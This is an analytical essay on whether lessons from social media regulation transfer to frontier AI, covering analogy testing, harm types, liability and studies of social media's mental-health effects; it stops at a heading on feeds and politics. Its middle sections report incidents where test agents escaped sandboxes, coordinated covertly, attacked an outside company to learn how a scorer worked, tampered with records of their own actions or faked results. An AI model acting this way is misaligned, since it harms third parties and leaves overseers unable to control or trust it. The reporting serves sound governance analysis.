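# Where the social media analogy fits and fails for frontier AI governance

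## The argument from social media to AI, and how to test it

A social media platform, such as Facebook, TikTok or X (formerly Twitter), hosts and ranks its users' posts and connects users to one another. Software chooses what each user sees, largely by predicting what that user will click on, share or keep watching. Most platforms are free to use and make their money from advertising.

In the United States, the main legal rules are older than the platforms. Section 230, passed in 1996, shields online services from most liability for what their users post, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 gives them a safe harbour for copyright claims. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006. During the Arab Spring in the early 2010s, many people still celebrated social media as a force for democracy. Russia then interfered in elections, people used the platforms to incite violence in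 Myanmar, and the consultancy Cambridge Analytica abused Facebook users' data. By 2018, "techlash" was runner-up for Oxford's word of the year, as Vykhrest (2025) recounts in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*. The European Union adopted its general data protection law in 2016 and the Digital Services Act, which among other things requires audits of large platforms, in 2022. Congress did much less. In *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) could name only one act of Congress, the TikTok ban, that was meant to substantially rein in the platforms' social and political effects.

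Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents built on them. The best-known are language models, which are trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. They answer a question by making that prediction repeatedly. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude lets people use a language model by typing messages. An agent is a model with tools that let it run programs, use websites and work on a task for a long time without new instructions.

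### Four premises

Many people who watched the first story now believe they are watching it again. Evins (2025), in *I had a front-row seat to the social media revolution*, drew on his years in policy jobs at Twitter and Meta to argue that the AI industry is making the same mistakes. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Social media did serious harm.
2. Earlier rules would have reduced that harm.
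3. AI resembles social media in the respects that matter.
4. Similar rules would work for AI.

From these it follows that governments should regulate AI early, before the harm has built up.

Each premise can be false while the others are true. The first is false if the harms are small or have other causes. The second is a counterfactual claim that its defenders usually assert without much argument. *Memetic Capture* (2026), for example, claims that mechanisms for prior approval and international coordination might have substantially reduced the cultural harm of recommendation algorithms if they had existed in the early 2010s. That may be true, but critics reply that early rules would not have helped. The third premise can be true of one kind of AI and false of another. The fourth can be false even where AI closely resembles social media, for instance because the rule requires skills that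 no regulator has.

The argument depends on all four premises being true, so it can be doubtful even when each premise is likely. Someone who thinks the first premise is 80 percent likely, and each later premise 80 percent likely if the earlier ones hold, should put the probability of all four at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. This limits how much the comparison with social media can support the case for regulating AI. Someone who rejects every premise may still want strict rules because of what AI itself does.

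### How to test an analogy

People have compared AI to many things besides social media. Maas's *AI is Like…*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, reviews these metaphors and analogies and why they matter for policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* distinguishes between using an analogy to suggest an idea worth investigating and using it as a reason to believe a conclusion. Almost any similarity is enough for the first use. A legislator who votes for an AI bill because of what happened with Facebook is relying on the second.

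An argument from social media to AI needs more than a resemblance between the two. The philosopher Paul Bartha, in *Analogical Reasoning and Plausibility in the Sciences*, starts from a principle of Mary Hesse's. In the familiar case, the features that the two cases share must be causally related to the further feature that the argument projects onto the new case. There must also be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of relation holds in the new case. As a test for governance, this means that a lesson from social media transfers only if AI has the feature that made the lesson true of social media.

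One lesson from social media is that outside researchers need access to company data. They needed it because only the platform company had records of what users saw and did, so nobody else could check its account of the effects. The same condition holds for a company that runs a chatbot, since it has the conversations and outsiders have no way to reconstruct them, so the lesson carries over. It would not carry over to an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anybody can download, when a user runs it on a private machine, because the developer then has no records of that use to share.

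The lesson that a service should remove unlawful material soon after a complaint does not work for chatbots. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, known as NetzDG, gave large platforms 24 hours to take down manifestly unlawful posts. Vykhrest considers the law excessively blunt. Whatever its merits, a takedown rule depends on the post staying up in public, where other people can report it. A chatbot gives its answer to one person in private, so no third party sees it to report it, and if the answer contained a workable recipe for a poison, deleting it a day later would achieve nothing. A rule about what the model will produce might serve the same purpose, but the record of takedowns could not justify it.

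### The published comparisons

Data scientist Nathan Sanders and security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote the best-known comparison, *Let’s Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* (2024), for MIT Technology Review. They named five attributes through which social media had harmed society and argued that AI has all five.

The first is advertising, which led platforms to put engagement above everything else. Sanders and Schneier expected AI companies to come under pressure to place advertisements inside conversations, where a user would struggle to tell a good answer from a paid one. Advertising leads to the second attribute, surveillance, because targeting advertisements requires data about users, and a personal assistant would need to know more about its user than a phone or a search engine does. The third, virality, is the instant reach that a platform can give to any post, and the most outrageous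 posts tend to spread furthest. The fourth, lock-in, is the difficulty of leaving a service that holds one's friends and photographs. The AI equivalent would be an assistant that has spent years learning its user's habits. The last, monopolization, depends partly on lock-in. Network effects, by which a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, push a few firms to the top, and lock-in keeps them there.

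These five pass the test to different degrees. Advertising and surveillance transfer to any chatbot funded by advertising, because the incentive is the same. Virality barely applies to AI. In one of the essay's examples, a botnet of more than 1,100 Twitter accounts that appeared to run on ChatGPT, the model wrote the posts but a social media platform spread them. Lock-in transfers, but through a different mechanism. Users stay on Facebook because other people are there, whereas they would stay with an assistant because of the knowledge it has stored, so a right to take their data to a competitor might achieve more for AI than it could for social media. Monopolization requires network effects or another force with the same effect, and the essay infers that force from OpenAI's success more than it demonstrates it.

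Much of the essay is also prediction. Sanders and Schneier wrote that AI companies "will be pressured" to do as the platforms did, which is a reasonable prediction about incentives but not yet an observed similarity. They thought the biggest mistake with social media was leaving it unregulated, and they proposed remedies ranging from transparency about training data to antitrust enforcement and AI systems built by government. In 2025, they returned to the subject and described four choices: whether courts and agencies hold AI to existing law, whether Congress protects privacy, whether states tax AI companies for the costs they impose, and which products people choose to use.

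Ruth Appel, a communication researcher at Stanford, went about it more systematically. Appel (2024), in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, compared the two technologies by their affordances, the features that characterise a medium. She took several from the linguist Herbert Clark's work on face-to-face conversation and added others of her own. Her table has 21 rows, and generative AI and social media match on twelve. Both record what users do, adapt to them, learn patterns from data, hide their workings, carry content on any subject and moderate that content. The remaining matches are spatial separation, self-determination, self-expression, instantaneity, evanescence, and the opacity of algorithmic decisions. They differ on nine:

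| Feature | What it means | Generative AI | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct connection | The medium is itself the conversation partner | Yes | No |
| User connections | The medium connects users to other users | No | Yes |
| Dialogue by default | Actions occur in a dialogue | Yes | No |
| Single output | The user usually gets one result at a time | Yes | No |
| Infinite content | Content keeps coming without a request | No | Yes |
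| General purpose | The medium serves many functions | Yes | No |
| Invisible moderation | Users do not see most of the moderation | Yes | No |
| Moderation before generation | Moderation comes before the user receives the content | Yes | No |
| Simultaneity | Users can receive and produce content at once | No | Yes |

Appel argued that, for regulation, these differences are mostly of degree, not kind. In the version presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Appel (2025) draws four recommendations from the comparison: countering bias and the perception of it, addressing specific concerns such as young people's wellbeing and election integrity, funding computational social science, and taking a more global view.

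The claim is defensible for Appel's purpose, because she limited the paper to content moderation, meaning decisions about what a service shows or a model produces, and both industries must make such decisions under public suspicion of bias. It is weaker as a general verdict because some rows of the table matter more than others. Both media recede quickly from attention when the user stops, which Appel calls "evanescence", but this similarity matters little to any law. The fact that only social media connects users to each other matters a great deal to competition law. AI can also write software as well as conversation, which raises questions that no content rule was meant to answer. Agents fit the table badly too, because a system that works through a long task by itself is not giving a single output in a dialogue. Appel herself noted differences outside the table, including business models,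 unsettled liability, and some writers' view that AI's destructive potential may be much greater.

The third comparison is more about governments than products. Napoli and Adi (2025), in *On moving fast and breaking things.. again*, identified three missteps in the governance of social media: treating innovation as the guiding principle, relying on self-regulation, and doing without a dedicated regulator. These lessons apply to AI if institutional features recur, such as a legislature that defers to a young industry or a company that must choose between safety and revenue. Such features may well recur whatever the software does, so these lessons could apply to more kinds of AI than most of Appel's or Sanders and Schneier's. But all three comparisons are about generative AI, mainly products that produce text and images for the public, and none is intended to show that social media teaches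 anything about a catastrophe caused by a frontier model.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The call for early rules rests on an older idea about timing, which David Collingridge set out in 1980 in *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that when a technology is new, society can still control it but knows too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes him as saying that by the time those consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". This is because of entrenchment, in which people, firms and institutions have arranged themselves around the technology and resist changes to it.

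Advocates of early AI rules rely on the second half of the dilemma, with social media as their example of entrenchment. But the first half supports the opposite policy equally well, so the dilemma alone doesn't show which side is right. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) reports that the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan warned against smothering AI in bureaucracy "at this early stage".

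Collingridge still saw ways to keep technology under control. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars constantly cite his dilemma but neglect these proposals. He favoured decisions that society can correct, where mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to fix (he called this expense the "control cost"). That means keeping several technical options open and preferring small units with low fixed costs. He distrusted technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. By this standard, a chatbot's settings are easy to change, but the data centres behind frontier AI are not.

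Later experience also suggests that the dilemma is less severe. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article published before the current chatbots, treats knowledge and control as separate conditions that vary from case to case. Engineers found it hard to calculate the risks of nuclear power and civil aviation in advance, yet according to the article both industries became very safe. The dangerous activity took place in relatively few facilities or in standardised machines, competent organisations ran them, and nobody seriously opposed strict precautions. Control is harder where the risk depends on how people behave around a technology, as the article says of smartphones and social media. Rules are hardest to target where one name covers a loose group of activities, because they then cover too much or too little. The article lists artificial intelligence as an example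 of this problem.

### Consumer chatbots and frontier capabilities

The analogy with social media has at least two targets. One is the consumer chatbot, which raises concerns about how a product affects its users: manipulation, dependence, privacy, false information, and harm to children. The other is frontier capability, meaning what the strongest models and agents can do, including breaking into computer systems or helping somebody make a weapon. The victims of these harms may never have used the product. The same model can raise both kinds of concern, so the distinction separates questions rather than software.

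Two writers in the magazine Tech Policy Press took opposite sides on this within days of each other. Barrington (2025), in *Generative AI is Neither Too Unprecedented Nor Too New to Regulate*, argued that the harms of generative AI are old ones at a new scale and speed, and that existing frameworks for product liability and safety should govern them. She set aside artificial general intelligence as a prospect that serves to excuse inaction. Vykhrest, who used to work on safety at TikTok, also wanted AI companies to learn from the platforms, but she called the potential harm "qualitatively different", because frontier systems generate, decide and act, whereas social media amplified what users had written. They disagree less than it seems, because they were discussing different harms. Barrington's main example was a video generator that lets people impersonate others, while Vykhrest had in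 mind cyberattacks, help with weapons development and loss of control over agents.

The dilemma of timing applies differently to chatbots and frontier capabilities. With chatbots, regulators already know a good deal about how an engagement-driven product can hurt its users, and entrenchment is the nearer problem. Sanders and Schneier wrote in 2025 that about half of Americans were using AI daily. Regulators know less about frontier capabilities, and waiting to learn more may mean not acting until an accident happens. Collingridge's advice to proceed by correctable steps assumes that mistakes can still be corrected, which might not be true of the worst outcomes Vykhrest lists.

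## Diffuse harms and catastrophic harms

How long a government can afford to wait for evidence depends on the kind of harm it is waiting to see. A diffuse harm falls thinly on many people over a long time, so that single cases are hard to trace to a cause. A catastrophic harm is very large and comes from one event or a short chain of events. Writers who compare the two technologies usually call the harms of social media diffuse and the worst harms of frontier AI catastrophic. Each label bundles five properties, and a real harm can have some of them without the rest. Here are two imagined cases that fit the labels well:

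| Dimension | A platform slightly worsens its users' mood | An attacker starts a pandemic with an AI model's help |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the worst case | Small for each person, perhaps large in total | Millions of deaths |
| Spread over people | Many people, each affected a little | Starts in one place, may reach everyone |
| Delay | Years | Weeks or months |
| Reversibility | Partial | None for the dead |
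| Ease of tracing the cause | Hard, even with good data | Easier for the outbreak, hard for the model's part in it |

The larger the worst possible harm, the fewer mistakes a society can withstand. When a harm is spread across many people who each lose a little, they rarely organise politically. Delayed harms build up before anybody notices them, and if nobody can trace the cause, nobody learns from the case or is held responsible. Collingridge's correctable steps are possible only when later action can undo or compensate for the harm. Frontier developers also distinguish between reversible and irreversible harms. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, has separate arguments for the two kinds of threat.

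### How a small average effect adds up

Diffuse harms can be large in total even when the effect on each person is small. Suppose that scores for depressive symptoms follow a normal distribution and that 5 percent of people score above a clinical threshold, which puts the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the average. If something raises everyone's score by 0.1 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.545 standard deviations above the new average, and about 6.1 percent of people score above it. In a population of 10 million, the number above the threshold rises from 500,000 to about 612,000.

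These numbers are illustrative. Researchers still dispute the size of social media's average effect on mental health and how much of it is causal. The example also assumes that everyone's score changes by the same amount. If a vulnerable minority accounts for the whole average change, the number of new cases could be higher or lower.

No individual would notice a shift of this size. A random person from after the shift would score higher than a random person from before it about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if nothing had changed. About 18 percent of the 612,000 people above the threshold are there because of the shift, but no examination could identify which ones. A consumer chatbot with a large enough audience could do harm in the same way.

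### Myanmar

The worst episode in the history of social media was catastrophic rather than diffuse. In August 2017, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and nearly 725,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh within a year. In 2018, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar described an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths as conservative and called for senior generals to be investigated and prosecuted for genocide.

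The mission also examined Facebook, which for most users in Myanmar was the internet. It found that people had used Facebook to spread hatred and that the company's response had been "slow and ineffective". It did not measure how much of the violence the posts had caused. It said this needed a thorough independent examination, and regretted that Facebook could not supply data on the spread of hate speech in the country.

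Facebook, now Meta, commissioned its own assessment from the consultancy BSR, which published it in November 2018. The company accepted the conclusion that, before 2018, it had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence offline. BSR also described causes outside Facebook's control, including weak rule of law and low digital literacy among new internet users.

On the five dimensions, Myanmar is a mixed case. The harm was enormous and irreversible, and it fell on one minority. The hatred built up over years, but the mass killing took weeks. Investigators could identify the army units responsible, but nobody has isolated Facebook's contribution. Social media can therefore contribute to harm that is severe and fast, so the potential for extreme harm does not by itself make AI different.

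The harms still differ in how they come about. Facebook spread the incitement, but the army supplied the weapons and soldiers. With frontier AI, the concern is that a model could replace some of the skilled people a large attack has needed until now, or that agents could carry out an attack that nobody ordered.

### What developers report about dangerous capabilities

The evidence on skills comes largely from the developers. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new ones. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could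 significantly help well-resourced attackers.

By November 2026, Anthropic had still not declared CB-2 reached. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise in which expert teams worked on difficult biological and chemical problems with the newest model. In one scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work. thezvi agreed with the decision on CB-2 but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what result would have changed it. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on the preceding model and found that the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May.

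There is also some evidence of attempted misuse. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, reported that Anthropic had blocked several requests for research that could have supported biological weapons. One user wanted help with a grant application for work to make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. Experts disagreed about what such cases meant. Wain-Hobson, in *Anthropic Park 2*, quotes the virologist Marc Eloit, who had seen no example that would have been impossible without AI, though he thought AI put the methods within reach of more people. The biologist Kevin Esvelt was very worried but said none of it was evidence of an imminent attack. Wain-Hobson found it telling that users in all five published biological cases had tried to hide who they were.

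In cybersecurity, the results are easier to check. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own test. Defenders use the same skill. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said the model found roughly twice as many vulnerabilities as its predecessor.

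These findings don't show that anyone has used a frontier model to cause a catastrophe, or that an untrained person could. A plan can impress graders without producing a working weapon, and a model that finds a flaw in a program may not be able to shut down a power grid. Developers also evaluate their own models, and they have reasons both to advertise a model's power and to avoid concluding that it has reached a threshold that would require more expensive safeguards. The findings support the weaker claim that companies can no longer rule out serious help to attackers with much confidence.

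### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without any person telling them to. The attack grew out of a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent is given software with a known vulnerability and must exploit that vulnerability to retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag". OpenAI wanted to learn what its models could do, so it ran them with weaker safeguards than its public products have. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without open access to the internet.

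Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other. Agents stuck on such tasks kept going, found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared system for installing software, and used flaws in that system to reach the internet.

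OpenAI let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, send two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to investigate at the company for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) estimated that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent took part.

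The agents attacked Hugging Face in order to cheat. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they assumed in their written reasoning that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR found that they attacked more to learn how the scorer worked than to steal answers. OpenAI had never switched on the check they were trying to defeat. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway because it might help the group. At least 20 percent of the agents in METR's dataset showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent tampered with them, in what looked to METR like small tests.

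OpenAI's agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face caught the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents on 20 July, a day after an alert about suspicious activity in its own network. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had missed earlier signs, and one of its teams had seen an agent use a message board in late May.

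OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, said it was a major one and might be the last. The incident is good evidence that agents can coordinate on a large scale, attack an outside company without instructions and stay undetected by their developer for more than a week. But it was not a catastrophe. Nobody died, the damage fell mainly on two companies, and the agents were pursuing a test score rather than trying to harm people or escape human control. OpenAI had also weakened the safeguards on purpose.

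By agreement, METR's study did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The investigators could not run the main model themselves, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable.

### Other incidents with agents in 2026

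Other evidence of a pattern has accumulated. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) keeps a running record of tests in which AI agents accidentally attacked real organisations. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three such incidents, involving six runs. Its instructions had wrongly told the model that everything was a simulation with no internet access. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins. Google had known about its cases for some time but disclosed them only after a newspaper asked. The Decoder reported that by late July METR had counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers had acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results.

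The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in 10 of its 122 runs. Most came from a single agent, which made a sustained effort to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no real-world harm. According to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, agents in an outside evaluation in October probed the research group's website and impersonated its staff, but reached no private data.

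The rate in Anthropic's review is about one run in 23,500. Developers run so many agents that even this low rate can produce a steady supply of incidents, much as a small average shift produces many new patients. Most of these cases come from security tests, where developers ask for attacks and often remove safeguards, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use.

In October 2026, American agencies published a definition of a "control incident", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The definition excludes cases where an outsider has tricked the agent. Social media governance has no close equivalent, because its rules mostly concern what users do through a platform and what the company chooses to recommend.

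### Could the worst harms of AI also be slow?

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that an AI catastrophe need not be sudden. She contrasts decisive risk, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms interact. Manipulation erodes trust, insecure systems fail more often, surveillance grows, and economic disruption weakens the institutions that might have responded. Society becomes less resilient until it collapses under a shock it could once have absorbed. Most of the damage happens before that shock, though the shock may look like the cause.

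Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe another slow route in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. This dependence gives ordinary people influence beyond their votes, but it weakens if AI takes over most of the work. A company that keeps its human staff loses to cheaper rivals, and a state that refuses to automate falls behind others, so each step makes sense to whoever takes it. Companies and states that no longer depend on people can then use their wealth to shape politics and culture in their own favour. People might permanently lose the ability to steer their societies, even if no AI system ever rebels.

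Harms like these would be vast and perhaps irreversible, but also slow, widely spread and hard to trace, so they fit both labels. If Kasirzadeh or Kulveit and colleagues are right, social media is a better guide to frontier AI than the picture of sudden catastrophe suggests, and a rule that applies only when one model passes a danger threshold would not address these harms. However, their case rests on plausible mechanisms and scenarios, and neither paper measures a decline that has already gone far. The route that Kulveit and colleagues describe also requires AI to replace human labour on a scale that many economists doubt.

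The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the catastrophic framing for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them are separate processes, and that adoption is slow wherever errors are dangerous. They expect the main effects of AI to take decades, which leaves time to adapt. They also think the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but an email filter can catch the fraud. They think slow harms such as inequality, concentrated power and the erosion of trust matter far more than sudden catastrophes.

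The Hugging Face attack gives them some support. The agents used leaked credentials and weaknesses in shared infrastructure, which are familiar security problems, and the victim's own defenders caught the agents. But slow adoption offers little protection in a case like this, because the main model was internal and no customer had adopted it. The email example also has limits, because a filter that misses one fraud in a hundred is still useful, while a single failure to stop an engineered pathogen could be intolerable.

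### When lawsuits are enough

The prospect of a lawsuit can make a company careful even without a safety rule, because the company expects to pay for the harm it causes. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell identified four considerations for judging when this works: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the full harm, whether victims would sue, and how much lawsuits and regulation each cost.

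Liability works well when companies understand their own risks better than a regulator does, because they can choose the cheapest precautions. Liability is also often cheaper than regulation, since courts act only after harm occurs, while a regulator must supervise everybody all the time. Safety rules set beforehand become more attractive when the harm could exceed a company's assets or when the company is likely to escape a suit. Shavell noted that a company may escape because the harm is so dispersed that no victim finds a suit worthwhile, because it appears only years later, or because nobody can show who caused it.

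The obstacle to liability for diffuse harm from social media is that suits are unlikely to succeed. In the illustration above, about 18 percent of the people beyond the clinical threshold were there because of the shift. Civil courts in the United States generally require a claimant to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. On that evidence alone, all 612,000 would lose, including the 112,000 who were harmed, and the company would pay nothing. Section 230 adds a legal obstacle to the statistical one. Ability to pay matters less for the largest platforms, though Myanmar is again an exception. Rohingya refugees sued Meta in December 2021, more than four years after the killings began, for at least $150 billion, more than the company's revenue that year.

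The main difficulty with catastrophic harm from frontier AI is the size of the damage. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets does something that has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage (again, invented numbers). The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can lose at most its $10 billion, so its expected liability is only $10 million. If it cares only about money, it will refuse a $50 million precaution, even one that would remove the whole risk. Insurance would help only if it covered far more than the developer owns. Tracing the harm can also fail, particularly when an attacker runs an open-weight model privately. The developer also cannot recall weights it has released.

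Shavell's point about knowledge still supports liability. Developers know more about their models than any regulator does, even if OpenAI's leaders did not know what their own agents were doing. A detailed technical rule could easily require the wrong precaution. This favours rules that make companies test, keep records and carry enough insurance, but let them choose many of the safeguards.

Courts are much better suited to some other AI harms. Vykhrest mentions lawsuits by parents whose teenage children died by suicide after using AI companions. Causation is still hard to prove in these cases, but the victim is identifiable and the company may have a record of every conversation. The Hugging Face attack also had a known victim, limited damage and a defendant able to pay. Yet Hugging Face could not name that defendant until OpenAI came forward, so even here a lawsuit would have depended on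 the developer keeping good records and admitting what they showed.

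## What studies of social media harm have found

The case for regulating AI early starts from the premise that social media did serious harm. People who make that case usually mean two diffuse harms: worse mental health, especially among teenagers, and more hostile politics. Researchers have studied both for more than a decade and still disagree about how much of each harm social media caused.

### Why the question is hard

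People choose how much they use social media. A teenager who is already depressed may spend more time on Instagram, so heavy users could be unhappier than light users even if Instagram had no effect on anybody. Bullying at school or trouble at home could also cause both the depression and the heavy use. Researchers can adjust only for the differences between heavy and light users that they have measured.

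Use is also hard to measure. Most studies ask people to estimate their screen time. Parry and colleagues (2021) pooled studies that compared such estimates with device records and found a correlation of only about 0.38. If the errors are random, they make real effects look smaller. For example, a true correlation of 0.16 between use and low mood would show up as about 0.06 (0.16 × 0.38). But the errors may not be random. People who feel bad about using their phones too much may overestimate their hours, which would make the link look stronger than it is.

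Experiments that remove one person at a time from social media would also miss any harm it does to whole groups of friends. A teenager who quits Instagram on their own loses touch with the people who stay, whereas a class that quits together might find other ways to meet. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American students wanted an average of about $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while everyone else stayed. But they would have paid about $28 to have everyone at their university taken off it, themselves included. A platform can therefore leave its users worse off as a group even when each of them has a good reason to stay.

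The largest experiments have also needed the cooperation of the companies, which hold the data.

### Correlations in large surveys

A researcher with a large survey can define well-being by dozens of questions, measure technology use in several ways and adjust for various background factors. Some combinations of these choices will usually give an alarming result and others a reassuring one. To address this, the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski used specification curve analysis in a 2019 study, listing the defensible combinations, running a very large number of them and examining the whole range of results. Their three datasets covered 355,358 people. Adolescents who used more digital technology had slightly lower well-being, but technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation. In *Improving Transparency*, her thesis version of the study, Orben judged the effects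 "probably too small to warrant policy change".

A 0.4 percent share of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, the square root of 0.004. Scientific American reported that in one of the datasets, the link with low well-being was 2.7 times as strong for smoking marijuana and 4.3 times as strong for bullying.

However, the conclusion about policy doesn't follow from the percentage. If exposure raised depressive symptom scores by 0.1 standard deviations in half of a population, the same shift as in the earlier example, it would explain only about 0.25 percent of the variation in scores but still cause many new cases.

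The 2019 study also grouped social media with other technology, including television and games. When Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to social media, they found correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 with poor mental health among girls.

Surveys that follow the same children for years can at least show whether social media use or symptoms came first. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues, 2026) used annual surveys of 1,195 young people in Melbourne. It compared the symptoms, a year later, of those who reported more than two hours of social media a day and those who reported less than one. After adjusting for earlier mental health, bullying, sleep, parental support, previous social media use and other factors, it found 6.3 more cases of high depressive symptoms per 100 people among the heavier users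 (95 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 9.9). For girls aged 12 to 13, the estimate was 10.8 more per 100, with a wider interval of 2.7 to 18.9. The overall results for anxiety were inconclusive.

This is some of the better evidence that young teenagers are especially vulnerable, but it relies on self-reported hours and assumes that the adjustments removed every other important difference between heavy and light users. About 79 percent of participants also had some missing data, which the researchers filled in statistically. The researchers wrote in 1News' *How does social media affect children's mental well-being* (2026) that a single study should not inform national legislation on age limits.

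### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook's early expansion gave researchers something closer to an experiment. After starting at Harvard in 2004, Facebook opened to other colleges in stages. *Social Media and Mental Health*, by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022), compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with changes over the same period at colleges that had not. This comparison controls for permanent differences between colleges and for anything that affected students nationwide at once. It also captures effects on groups of friends, because Facebook opened to a whole campus at the same time.

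"Social Media and Mental Health" (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) used about 430,000 survey responses and found that Facebook's arrival at US colleges worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job. Other evidence in the paper suggested that students were comparing themselves unfavourably with their peers.

The method assumes that mental health at the early and late colleges would otherwise have followed the same trend, which nobody can check directly. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) points out that Facebook had no news feed during this period, so its effects could be quite different two decades later.

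### Paying people to log off

A randomised experiment avoids self-selection because chance decides who stops using the platform. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and two co-authors ran an early one before the 2018 American midterm elections and published it in 2020 as *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*. Among roughly 1,700 Facebook users, those who deactivated their accounts for four weeks freed up about an hour a day and reported well-being about 0.09 standard deviations higher. They also knew less about the news and held less polarised political views.

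The larger experiment, run before the 2020 presidential election, involved 19,857 adult Facebook users and 15,585 adult Instagram users. Allcott and colleagues offered a random 27 percent of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and gave the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week, so everyone knew the study was about deactivation. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. The people who stayed off Facebook for longer scored 0.060 standard deviations better. The gain for Instagram was 0.041, but it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the many other outcomes they had tested.

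These effects are small. The average psychological intervention in one meta-analysis improved emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations. Yet in the earlier example, an improvement of 0.060 standard deviations for everyone would reduce the number of people above the clinical threshold from 500,000 to about 441,000. This assumes a better score on three questions about mood means fewer clinical symptoms.

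Nobody under 18 took part in the trial, and participants quit Facebook or Instagram individually while their friends stayed. They also stayed off for only five weeks longer than the control group, so the results might differ for someone who never joined. People who gave up Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, so the experiment mostly compared Instagram with other uses of a phone. Analyses that were not planned in advance suggested that the Instagram effect came from women under 25 and the Facebook effect from people over 35, but these findings need confirmation.

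Allcott and colleagues also applied standard correlational methods to their own data, and the results differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions. This is a problem for both sides of the debate, since a weak correlation is no more trustworthy than a strong one.

### Feeds and political hostility

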